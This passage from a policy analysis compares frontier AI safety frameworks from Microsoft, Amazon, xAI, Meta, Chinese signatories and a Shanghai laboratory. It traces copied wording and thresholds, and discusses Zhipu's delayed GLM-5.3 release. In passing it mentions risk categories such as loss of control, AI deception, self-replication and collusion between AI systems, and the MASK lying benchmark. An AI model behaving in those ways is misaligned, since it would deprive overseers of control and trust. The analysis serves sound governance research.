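SL3 is the most common goal, and a sensible one for companies that worry about criminals and terrorists. G42 states the highest goals, though it is far from the largest developer here. Ranking companies by the attackers they say they aim to stop would put G42 ahead of Google and Microsoft, which suggests that such a ranking is a poor measure of actual security.

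### Goals without controls

RAND attached controls to its goals because it thought that when a theft could endanger the public, outsiders needed a clearer idea of how a company's measures translate into security. General cybersecurity frameworks have moved towards letting each organisation decide what it needs, which works well when the organisation suffers the consequences of its own mistakes. But companies can reach very different conclusions about what it takes to stop the same attacker.

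If frameworks state a security goal without specifying controls, two companies could both promise to stop cybercrime groups even though a few dozen people can reach the weights at one and thousands can at the other. RAND's experts disagreed about this number. Some wanted it in the low tens, and others thought such a limit unnecessary or unrealistic. A company that adopts only the goal doesn't have to disclose what limit, if any, it sets.

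The list of controls also exposes gaps. RAND stresses that strong protection against one type of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another, because a thief needs only one way in. A company with excellent network security may have forgotten a less secure copy of the weights on another system. Checking every item could reveal a copy that a general judgement that security is "strong enough" might miss.

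Security goals can also be unclear about whether they cover a single attempt or all attempts. G42's "highly unlikely" could refer to either, and the two readings require very different security. If a company faces 20 independent attempts in a year and has a 95% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. RAND's feasibility scores refer to a single operation, and RAND warns that the overall risk is higher when there are many.

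Amazon, by contrast, says it uses confidential computing, which RAND requires at SL4, and hardware security tokens, which belong to SL2. It doesn't say which attackers these measures should stop, so readers can check some of the measures but can't tell whether they are enough.

Google defends leaving out the controls by saying that it follows RAND's goals and principles, not its "benchmarks", because AI security is an active area of research and the right measures will change. It also quotes RAND's caveat that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". RAND expected to correct them over time, and warned that a rigid list can distract a company from its particular weaknesses. Another reason to leave out the controls is that a detailed public description of a company's defences could help an attacker, and RAND's SL4 controls include treating such details as sensitive.

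Later work supports Google's point that a goal can outlast its first list of controls. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* keeps RAND's definition of SL5 but sets out new requirements for AI data centres, arguing that the industry needs standards that it can update and that don't hamper its work too much. But it replaces outdated controls with better ones rather than doing without them. Goals also change, as when Google moved from level 2 to 2+ after 14 months.

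RAND's caveat doesn't justify leaving the controls out either. RAND meant the benchmarks to inform a security team's decisions, and a company can follow that advice by publishing a dated list of its controls, explaining where it departs from RAND's and sharing the most sensitive details only with an auditor. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Google's framework partly do this, with footnotes on what a level "may include". Google's first framework was more concrete. An outsider could ask whether Google had moved its developers to tamper-resistant workstations and get a yes or no answer, but would have to trust a statement that Google's controls are "generally aligned with RAND SL 2".

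## Microsoft, Amazon and other North American signatories

Google removed its table of concrete security measures on 4 February 2025. Four days later, Microsoft (2025) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes several of those measures in almost the same words. Microsoft and Amazon are useful to compare with Naver and G42 because Microsoft and Amazon are large American companies and members of the Frontier Model Forum. If they also copied, inexperience and distance from the field can't fully explain the borrowing.

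### Where Microsoft's wording came from

Microsoft's text has matches in all three early policies:

| Microsoft, 8 February 2025 | Earlier text | Date | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs" | Google, version 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | 13 identical words |
| "access control list hygiene" | Google, version 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Four identical words |
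| "hardened tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging" | Google, version 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Identical except for a comma |
| "novel zero-day exploit chains" | Anthropic, version 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Same phrase |
| Risk graded low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards | OpenAI, beta | 18 December 2023 | Same scale |
| Deployment only at "medium" or below after safeguards | OpenAI, beta | 18 December 2023 | Same rule |
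| Top CBRN grade for helping an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat" | OpenAI, beta | 18 December 2023 | OpenAI adds the word "vector" |

The first row is the best evidence of borrowing. Many companies worry about AI that automates AI research, but two drafters are unlikely to have independently written the same 13 words, including "a fraction of human labor costs". Google's second version says "at a competitive cost" instead, so the words come from the first version, perhaps through a text that quoted it.

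The security measures point to the same version of Google's framework. Microsoft calls for access control list "hygiene", which means keeping the list of who may open a file short and up to date. It also limits access to the weights of its most capable models to core research, safety and security teams, much as Google had wanted to stop people outside "the core research team" from reaching raw weights on their own. For high-risk models, Microsoft combines measures from Google's security levels 1 and 2, and it says that models at critical risk would "likely" need the workstations from level 3. Microsoft used Google's wording even though it also lists RAND's report, which has a much longer list of controls, among its references.

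The phrase from Anthropic is weaker evidence of borrowing because security specialists commonly use both of its terms. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, and an exploit chain combines several flaws in one attack. The match is significant mainly because it appears alongside the others.

Microsoft mostly paraphrased OpenAI rather than quoting it. The resemblance is easiest to see in the grades for CBRN weapons:

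| Grade | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Helps existing experts create a known threat | Gives an existing expert some help in developing a known threat |
| High | Enables an expert to develop a new threat, or anyone with basic training to create one | Helps an expert with a new threat, or a medium-skilled person with a known one |
| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone to create a known one, or completes the whole process itself | Helps an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or greatly lowers the barriers to a known one for a low-skilled person |

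Microsoft's framework follows the same order as OpenAI's at every step and omits only the case of a model that does everything itself. In cybersecurity, the top level in both frameworks includes new strategies against "hardened targets". Microsoft's first version has no counterpart to OpenAI's fourth category, persuasion.

Microsoft's grades for autonomy draw on both OpenAI and Google. OpenAI had reserved "critical" for, among other things, a model that does AI research on its own. Microsoft used Google's 13 words for its "critical" grade. It wrote the three lower grades itself, defining them largely by whether a task would take a person less than an hour, a few hours, or several days.

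Microsoft credits none of the three companies. It mentions advice from internal and external experts, several published security standards and the Frontier Model Forum.

### What came with the wording

Microsoft adopted OpenAI's procedure as well as its vocabulary. It scores each model before and after adding safeguards, sets security according to the first score, and deploys the model only if the second is low or medium. Its rule for stopping is stricter on paper, because Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, whereas OpenAI allowed further development of a model that still scored "high" after safeguards. However, Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient mitigation.

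Microsoft's "pre-mitigation" score has lost some of the purpose it served for OpenAI. OpenAI planned to give this score to versions of the model that were trained for a particular misuse and had no safeguards in place. Microsoft bases its score partly on a "holistic risk assessment", which includes the effect of "potential system-level mitigations".

Suppose a model gives an expert substantial help with a new pathogen, but Microsoft plans a filter that would block such requests. OpenAI's method would first score the model "high" and require stronger security. Under Microsoft's method, the planned filter could lower the first score to "medium", and the model would keep only baseline security, even though someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter. Microsoft may not intend to score models this way, but its text allows it.

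Microsoft designed its own screening process. Before any in-depth tests, it checks its most advanced models on benchmarks for six general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. It uses only benchmarks that are still difficult, typically those on which the best models score below 70%. The 2025 version required this screening for any model that used more than 10²⁶ operations in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training). This threshold is a fixed amount of computing, unlike the growth factors in the early policies.

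### The revision of February 2026

A year later, Microsoft (2026) revised the framework and kept every passage in the first table. The 13 words from Google are still there, although Google had replaced them before Microsoft first published them.

Microsoft did change the parts that it had written itself:

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models to screen | Those expected to be at the frontier, or above 10²⁶ operations | Those covered by the relevant laws, and heavily fine-tuned models |
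| Repeat of in-depth tests | At least every six months | After a material change in the model's risk |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Tracked dangers | Three | Five |

In the change log, Microsoft attributes the revision to new laws and the European Code of Practice, and says the new timing of in-depth tests follows "emerging industry standards". Google also retests later versions of a model only after a meaningful change, so loosening this rule has made the companies more alike. Microsoft still repeats its lighter screening every six months.

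The two new dangers are loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft defines both but sets no thresholds for either, saying it is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept. Until it finishes, neither can trigger the safeguards that a "high" or "critical" score would require.

### Amazon's Critical Capability Thresholds

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, also from February 2025, sets three "Critical Capability Thresholds". The name differs by one word from Google's "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon doesn't credit Google for it. Amazon thanks METR for feedback and cites a Frontier Model Forum brief for its two kinds of test: "maximal capability evaluations", which establish the most a model can do, and "safeguards evaluations", which check whether the protections work.

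Less of Google's mechanism came with the name:

| | Google, May 2024 | Amazon, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Seven, in four domains | Three, one each for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research |
| Warning before a threshold | Yes, with a safety buffer | None specified |
| When to test | Every 6x in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning | During training, before deployment and before major updates |
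| Safeguards | Two ladders of levels | One set of safety measures and one of security measures |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Hold deployment or development, or add protocols | Do not deploy |
| Who decides | No one named | Senior leadership, after a report to the model team's senior vice president, the chief security officer and legal counsel |

Amazon kept the basic if-then rule but dropped the early warning. It chooses safeguards only after finding that a model has met or exceeded a threshold. This may be soon enough for a chatbot that could help someone build a weapon, provided nobody steals the model's weights before those safeguards are in place.

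Amazon's rule would block only public deployment, which makes it a worse fit for automated AI research. Amazon's threshold in this area is a model that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous new models. A company could use such a model internally for months without releasing it, and that internal use would be a large part of the danger. The threshold is also higher than the first of Google's two for AI research, which a model would reach by, for example, making algorithms improve three times as fast.

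The name is therefore moderately good evidence that Amazon had read Google's framework, but poor evidence that Amazon adopted Google's system. Amazon's cyber threshold, for instance, has its own wording and covers a model that enables someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of the subject to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.

Nearly a year later, in January 2026, a team at Amazon used the framework to evaluate the company's Nova 2.0 Lite model in the same three domains (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026).

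### Magic and the direction of borrowing

A later signatory's policy can resemble an earlier one without having copied it. Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, published its policy in July 2024, with a passage on AI research that refers to "effective compute scaling". Anthropic's policy now has a similar threshold, but Anthropic added it in October 2024, three months after Magic's policy was published.

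The dates rule out the obvious explanation, that Magic copied the threshold from Anthropic's policy, but they don't prove that Anthropic copied Magic. Anthropic had been using effective compute since 2023 to decide when to test its models. Magic could have taken the concept from Anthropic and found a new use for it, which Anthropic then arrived at independently. Both may also have picked it up from others in the field.

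Magic's policy has much in common with the early policies. METR quotes it as covering cyberattacks, automated AI research, biological weapons, and models that copy themselves and adapt. Magic called its thresholds illustrative and promised to develop detailed tests with experts before deploying frontier coding models.

Microsoft had used the title *Frontier Governance Framework* since February 2025, before OpenAI used it. The words are too common to prove borrowing, but if one company took the title from the other, it was OpenAI.

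### Other ways to meet the same commitment

The Seoul commitments left signatories a lot of freedom. Meta, xAI, Cohere and Nvidia all signed them, and none of their first frameworks closely follows the design of an early policy.

**Meta** starts from bad outcomes and works back to the threat scenarios that could cause them. One outcome that METR quotes is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skills. The scenarios listed under it include one in which small groups do laboratory work. Meta stops development if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk.

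The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that this approach is attractive because the same ability can be useful or harmful. A company can therefore test against lasting scenarios of harm instead of treating the ability itself as the problem. The Forum also acknowledges that capabilities measure risk only indirectly, although they were the most common basis for thresholds.

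The weak point in Meta's framework is the word "uniquely". If two companies each have a model that could enable the same attack, each can argue that its own model doesn't uniquely enable it, and neither has to stop. Google's biological thresholds also compared a model with "other means", but the model only had to increase a person's ability to cause harm, not be the only way to cause it.

**xAI** relied on benchmark scores. The December 2025 version of its framework, by xAI (2025), sets two limits for deployment:

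- **Dangerous questions:** the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
- **Honesty:** the model must be dishonest in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

An outsider with access to the tests could check both numbers, which is more than most frameworks offer, but the limits are not very demanding. On a test with 200 restricted questions, a model could answer nine and pass, even if those were the nine most dangerous. A model that lied in 49% of the honesty cases would also pass. Both limits apply to a model with its safeguards on, so meeting them is little evidence of what a thief could do with the weights. xAI lists four benchmarks for dangerous knowledge and skills, including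 one with 40 hacking challenges, but sets no limit for any of them.

This version also contains leftover text, like the leftover that revealed copying in the Canadian trade treaty. The title of a paper on a different benchmark, followed by a stray "4", appears in the middle of a sentence about one biology benchmark. They look like a footnote and a page number from an earlier version of xAI's own document. xAI was reusing its own text, as drafters did in most of the extreme cases among the treaties.

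Cohere and Nvidia cover a wider range of risks. Cohere, a Canadian company, includes malicious uses such as malware and child sexual exploitation, as well as harmful outputs such as insecure code and illegal discrimination. Nvidia lists CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and large-scale unlawful discrimination. Nvidia's risk categories depend on what a model can do, what people will use it for and how independently it acts.

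METR notes that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains and don't focus only on catastrophes. This makes sense for companies that sell mostly to businesses, since a bank, for example, is more likely to face a discrimination claim over its software than to help someone acquire a biological weapon. It fits the Seoul commitments less well, because they were about severe risks. METR found conditions for halting development but not deployment in Nvidia's framework, conditions for halting deployment but not development in Amazon's, and neither in Cohere's.

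Two other American signatories don't have a comparable document. According to METR, IBM has summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Inflection AI has published nothing.

### xAI's rewrite of June 2026

The closest copying among these companies came late, from the one that had started with the most unusual design. xAI (2026) replaced its framework on 30 June 2026, about ten weeks after Google published version 3.1. Several passages are the same:

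| Passage in xAI's framework | Words in a row shared with Google's version 3.1 | Same words in version 3.0? |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to keep looking for other risk domains | 22 | No |
| Definition of harmful manipulation | 20 | Yes |
| Definition of CBRN risk | 17 | Yes |
| Statement about how to anticipate severe risks | 15 | Yes |

The first row shows that xAI used version 3.1 of Google's framework. Google wrote only of "severe risks" in version 3.0, but changed this to "significant or severe risks" in version 3.1, when it introduced its lower set of thresholds. xAI has the longer phrase. In the last row, both companies describe their "current understanding and approach of how" to deal with severe risks, an awkward phrase that two people are unlikely to have written separately.

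Footnotes in xAI's framework cite the European Code of Practice for its terminology and its choice of four risk domains, but xAI doesn't mention Google. The Code explains some of the overlap between companies. For example, Microsoft and xAI both describe loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Both were working with the Code, so they could have written similar descriptions without reading each other's frameworks.

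xAI left out the most important part of Google's framework. Google uses its definitions of risk to introduce specific Critical Capability Levels. xAI writes about "risk tiers" and about deciding "whether the threshold has been reached", but it doesn't set out any tiers or thresholds. It also dropped its two numerical limits. An outsider could have checked whether a model answered more than 1 in 20 dangerous questions, but has no way to check whether xAI found a risk "acceptable".

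Much of the older text survives, including the division of model behaviour into vulnerability to abuse, worrying tendencies and dangerous abilities. xAI no longer claims that its security can already stop a motivated non-state attacker. It now promises to maintain a documented security goal that also covers state-sponsored attackers.

### How the borrowing compares with Naver's and G42's

| Framework | Shared wording | Shared numbers | Shared design |
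|---|---|---|---|
| Naver, June 2024 | No long run | 3 months and 6x | None |
| G42, February 2025 | No long run | None | Two ladders of safeguards |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | 13 words in a row, and several phrases | None | Four grades, two scores and the "medium" limit |
| Amazon, February 2025 | "Critical Capability" | None | Basic if-then rule |
| xAI, June 2026 | 22 words in a row, and several other long runs | None | Parts of the risk management process |

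Companies both inside and outside the West copied wording. Microsoft borrowed more than Naver or G42 did, and from more sources. Its borrowing was also more coherent, because it took OpenAI's grades together with the rule that depends on them, whereas Naver took a testing interval without the threshold that gave it a purpose.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Microsoft and xAI, because they wrote in the same language as their sources. If a Korean drafter translated a sentence from Google and a colleague later translated it back into English, the numbers 3 and 6 would stay the same, but the sentence would no longer match word for word. Naver could therefore have borrowed more of Google's wording than a search for identical text would find.

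The amount of matching text is also small compared with trade treaties, many of which are mostly copied. Microsoft's exact matches come to a few dozen words in a 14-page document. xAI's matches are longer but cover only a small part of its framework.

The treaty research links heavy copying to limited capacity, which might help explain Naver's hurried framework. Limited capacity is a poor explanation for Microsoft's borrowing, because Microsoft had more than eight months and far greater resources. It may have seen no reason to rewrite definitions it agreed with.

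## Zhipu and other Chinese signatories

Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, but none appears to have published a framework. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, signed in May 2024. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, three days before the deadline. Evidence of borrowing in China therefore has to come from texts that these companies did not write themselves, mainly a set of industry commitments from December 2024 and a model framework that a Shanghai laboratory helped to write in 2025.

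### The publication record

In December 2025 METR listed all three Chinese companies among the signatories without a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports the same but cites METR's list, so it is not independent confirmation. It adds that eight of the twenty signatories had failed to publish, five of them from outside China. If those eight were a random selection from the twenty, they would include all three Chinese companies about 5% of the time (8/20 × 7/19 × 6/18). This suggests a link, but three companies are too few to show that being Chinese was the reason.

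The evidence on Zhipu is better because it comes from the company. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Zhipu gave its status as "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The institute also found none in the evidence it collected up to 3 June 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Zhipu published no framework for its GLM-5.2 model and didn't answer questions from the news site TechCrunch.

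A year earlier, Zhipu had given the opposite answer. Its replies in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) differ from the later ones in several ways:

| Question | Zhipu in 2025 | Zhipu in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of its safety framework | Published, implementation in progress | Not published yet |
| Safety research team | Confidential | A "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff, working on immediate product safety |
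| Plan for keeping human-level AI under control | Internal, because its models weren't at that level | Internal, because the field is changing fast and solutions are uncertain |
| Emergency measures in place | Four of the five listed | All five, including a full live drill |

Whoever filled in the 2025 survey may have been counting something else, such as an internal policy or the Seoul commitments themselves. That is more likely than Zhipu publishing a framework and then withdrawing it, which METR would probably have noticed. The 2026 answer is more believable because it makes the company look worse.

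Because nobody can find the framework Zhipu reported in the 2025 questionnaire, its other answers there are also harder to rely on. Zhipu said it had a written policy to tell a regulator if a model exceeded the company's "unacceptable-risk" threshold. It also said it had tested its flagship model by training it for dangerous tasks in at least three areas, including biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. If both answers are true, Zhipu had a capability threshold or something like it, and tested its models more aggressively than OpenAI, which reported no such training for its own flagship.

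### Possible reasons for not publishing

Chinese rules from August 2023 require providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion to register their models with a regulator and pass a security assessment before release. A recommended national standard from April 2025 covers 31 categories of risk, from discrimination to service reliability. A company that has done all this may see little point in writing another document for the Paris summit.

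However, Zhang and colleagues find that those rules mainly concern content and ordinary security, not the catastrophes that the Seoul commitments addressed. Official guidance does mention weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it isn't binding. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute attributed Zhipu's rating largely to Chinese regulation and criticized the strategy of deferring completely to the government on highly advanced AI as "complete passivity".

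Zhipu's business model may be another reason. The company publishes the weights of its flagship models, while the early policies assume that a company wants to keep its weights secret. If Zhipu had copied Google's security ladder and applied it to a dangerous capability, it could not have published the weights of any model with that capability. Naver and G42 could borrow from Google without giving up anything so central to their business. This can't be the whole explanation, because Meta published a framework while also releasing model weights.

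### The commitments of December 2024

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, endorsed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024, in an effort led by the state-backed Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that sixteen of them had not signed in Seoul. Zhipu was then the only Chinese company that had, so it must have been among the seventeen.

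Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, compared the Seoul and Chinese texts and found similar promises and "sometimes identical language". He concludes there are good reasons to believe the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming for severe threats | Yes | Yes |
| Openness about what models can and can't do | Yes | Yes |
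| Internal organisation for safety | Yes | Yes |
| Using AI to help solve global problems | Yes | Yes |
| Security of data and critical infrastructure | Less detailed | More detailed |
| Safety measures for open-source projects | No specific promise | A specific promise |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk, and steps to take if a model crosses one | Yes | No |

The case for borrowing is good, though weaker than it would be for two English texts, because the translator of the Chinese commitments may have chosen a phrase because it was familiar from Seoul. Some of the overlap is also standard vocabulary. The Chinese signatories promised continuous testing "throughout the model's lifecycle", and the Seoul signatories promised to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", but G42 and many technical standards also use the term "lifecycle". The combination of promises is stronger evidence, since a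 safety pledge would naturally include red-teaming and openness about a model's limits, but not a promise to use AI on the world's great problems.

The missing thresholds matter more than the shared wording. The Chinese signatories promised to set up ways of managing risks and to take "timely measures for remediation". That is enough only if a company can fix whatever it finds. If a model had a danger that nobody could fix, the Seoul text would require the company to hold the model back, but a promise of remediation would leave open what the company should do.

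Singer suggests an economic motive for leaving out the thresholds. China wanted to use AI to strengthen its economy. After its earlier crackdown on technology companies, the government was also trying to show that it wouldn't overregulate the industry, and red lines could have looked too restrictive.

His account also suggests why the Chinese text might not have credited its source. He writes that a basic idea keeps its legitimacy more easily in Chinese policy if people can trace it to Chinese roots, so China often launches its own version before joining an international effort. In 2023, for example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI summit. This motive seems unlikely for Naver or Microsoft. A company may copy to save work, but China had a use for its own text even if the content was similar.

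The alliance's working groups produced recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, which Singer says laid the foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The 2024 commitments may therefore be a better guide to future regulation than to what the companies were doing when they signed.

An updated version followed at the World AI Conference in July 2025, with five new signatories. According to Zhang and colleagues, the companies now promised to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which they read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. If so, the Chinese text had moved closer to the subject of the Seoul commitments, although a promise to "strengthen" assessment is hard to check without knowing how much a company did before.

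### Tests without published results

Signing a promise to test models has not led most Chinese companies to publish results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a SemiAnalysis study of 857 models from nine companies, including Zhipu and MiniMax. The research firm could match a published safety result to 31 of the models, and only nine had one by launch day.

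The numbers make the companies look somewhat worse than they should. The study goes back to 2021, so some of its models are older than either set of commitments, and its 857 models must include many minor releases that would never need a test for catastrophic risks. The companies may also have tested models without disclosing it. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for cyberattack skills and the ability to copy themselves, but has not published the results. Still, a smaller survey had a similar result. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, found published risk evaluations from only three of thirteen Chinese developers.

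### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, released the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They meant it as an example for developers to adopt, much like METR's templates. Chinese companies could then base their own frameworks on it instead of on a Western one.

Two kinds of line divide the risks into three zones:

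- **Green:** below the yellow line, a developer can deploy the model in the usual way and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the yellow line is an early warning. A model that approaches it needs stronger safeguards and more oversight before work continues.
- **Red:** the red line is an "intolerable threshold". Crossing it can lead to limits on further development or public release.

For example, one red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". This resembles the first half of the biological thresholds that OpenAI, Google and G42 use, but it doesn't specify whose barriers or how much they must be lowered. Even a good textbook lowers them slightly, so the developer needs tests to define what counts as crossing the line. The framework recommends several, including WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, which are both benchmarks from American organisations.

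| Feature | Nearest earlier text | Evidence of borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench | The benchmarks themselves | Certain: the framework names them |
| "Intolerable" thresholds | The Seoul commitments | Fairly strong |
| Yellow line before the red one | Google's early warnings, Anthropic's safety buffer | Weak |
| The term "red line" | Many | None |
| Analysis by environment, threat and capability | Nvidia's risk categories, in part | Weak |
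| Collusion between AI systems as a separate risk | Nothing in the early policies | None |

The word "intolerable", which was new in the Seoul text, is the best sign of borrowing that did not require acknowledgment. "Red line" is not useful evidence, because Chinese officials have long used the phrase for many kinds of limits, including the minimum area of farmland. The yellow line serves the same purpose as Google's early warning, but a company could also have derived it from the Seoul text, which calls for signatories to monitor how close a model is to a threshold.

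The main original part is the E-T-C method of risk analysis, in which an analyst considers the deployment environment (where people will use the model), the threat source (who or what might cause harm) and the enabling capability (which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible). The early policies mostly begin with the enabling capability.

Suppose a model can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The risk is small if the model runs on the developer's servers, behind filters, and only hospitals can use it. But if the developer publishes the weights, a terrorist can run the model at home without filters. A threshold based only on capability treats the two cases alike and leaves the difference to the safeguards. E-T-C includes the difference in the risk estimate, as Nvidia's risk categories had already done in part. This approach suits China, where many leading developers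 publish their weights, but it also gives a company more room to argue that a dangerous ability is harmless in its chosen setting.

The laboratory also refers to its own "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety should advance in step with capability, as a 45-degree line on a graph would show. This is more of an aspiration than a rule, since there is no common unit for measuring safety and capability.

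Unlike most template writers, the laboratory has used its own template. It analysed existing models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the analysis in February 2026. But a laboratory's study of other companies' models doesn't commit those companies to anything.

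None of the three Chinese signatories is known to have adopted the framework, though it would have been an easy way to publish a document if that were all they wanted. A company could have kept the framework's lines, filled in its own committees and announced that it had met the Seoul commitments, citing a respected Chinese institution as its source. That none is known to have done so suggests that a lack of suitable templates was not the obstacle, at least after July 2025.

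### The GLM-5.3 release

For two weeks in August 2026, Zhipu acted much as a company with a framework should. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay publishing the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It would use the delay to test and strengthen the safeguards. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

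The results that Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, quotes from Zhipu's own documentation show why the company was concerned:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting them) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two-hour version | 29 | 105 |

The model had become slightly better at finding flaws and far better at turning them into attacks. Zhipu called the ability "emergent" and wrote that it had developed faster than expected. Axios reports that Zhipu had deliberately trained the model on cybersecurity tasks, so only the size of the gain can have been a surprise. Anthropic and Google included safety buffers in their first policies to allow for jumps like this.

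A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no case before this delay of a Chinese lab "publicly justifying a delayed open release of model weights with safety considerations". This does not rule out that other Chinese companies delayed models for safety reasons without announcing it, or announced delays without giving a reason. Concordia promotes this kind of risk management in China, so it had reason to welcome an example, but it was also well placed to know of earlier ones.

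Zhipu published the weights on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the two weeks as an additional period of comprehensive safety evaluation. It also reports that the licence requires a security review only for companies that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. That rule may give Zhipu some influence over large cloud companies, but they are not the most likely attackers.

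Zhipu had added three layers of protection. It screened risky requests, monitored the model's activity and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. The first two work only on Zhipu's own servers. The trained refusals come with the weights but are easy to remove, as Anthropic had warned in its first policy. Zhipu acknowledged that it couldn't control how people would modify or use the model after its release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who wrote *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* for Anthropic, a competitor, judged that Zhipu had released the model without meaningful safeguards against misuse.

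The delay could still have helped, because defenders had two weeks to work with the model before attackers could download it, and Zhipu offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. A company can delay publishing a model's weights, but it can't control who uses the model after that.

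### Conduct without a text

The episode shows a problem with judging companies by their documents. A count of published elements, like METR's, would give Naver several points and Zhipu none. Yet Zhipu tested a model, found a dangerous ability, told the public and withheld the weights, which are most of the actions an if-then rule is meant to produce. A missing framework is therefore poor evidence that a company takes no precautions, though it is better evidence that the company hasn't committed to taking them again.

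It is also hard to tell whether the release depended on the test results, as it would under an if-then rule. Before the extra tests were finished, Zhipu announced a two-week delay, and it then published the weights on schedule. The tests may have gone well, or the date may have been fixed regardless of the results. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Zhipu had not named any result that would have made it wait longer or keep the weights private.

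The scope of the decision is just as unclear. Zhipu's public reasons concerned cyberattacks, but its previous model, GLM-5.2, had also raised the question of biological weapons. The Next Web reports that SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology, and that the model refused none of them. A framework with a biological threshold would have required Zhipu to say whether GLM-5.3 had reached it.

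Zhipu has also released the weights of a related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that requires no security review. That may be reasonable if Flash is much less capable of attacks. But Zhipu has not published a threshold, so it has no stated rule that the release could have broken. If it had published one, an outsider could ask whether Flash had reached it and, if so, whether Zhipu had tested Flash as thoroughly as the larger model.

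## Whether the signatories did what they published

Zhipu held back a dangerous model even though it had no framework requiring it to. A company can also publish a framework without changing what it does, and the only way to check is to look at what each company has done since publishing.

### What adoption would look like

Two older ideas from sociology help to separate adoption from template compliance. In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field grow alike:

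- **Pressure:** governments or others they depend on expect it. The Seoul commitments came with a deadline, and laws followed.
- **Imitation:** when nobody knows what works, copying a respected organisation feels safe. Naver's testing interval looks like an example.
- **Shared professionals:** the same experts advise several organisations and bring their ideas along. METR introduced the concept of these frameworks in 2023, helped Google, G42 and Amazon with theirs, and later reviewed Amazon's test results.

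A company can copy a practice for any of these reasons whether or not the practice works, but the reasons should lead to different conduct. A company that copies under pressure needs only to publish the document. One that imitates another may copy a rule without knowing its purpose. Copying through shared experts is the most promising, because people who know why a test exists can also help to run it.

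John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal policies because others regard them as proper, while the daily work continues separately. Such organisations tend to keep their goals vague and avoid close inspection, since either precise goals or inspection could expose the gap between policy and practice. The staff who write a safety policy may believe in it and still have no say over a product launch, so the gap needn't involve dishonesty.

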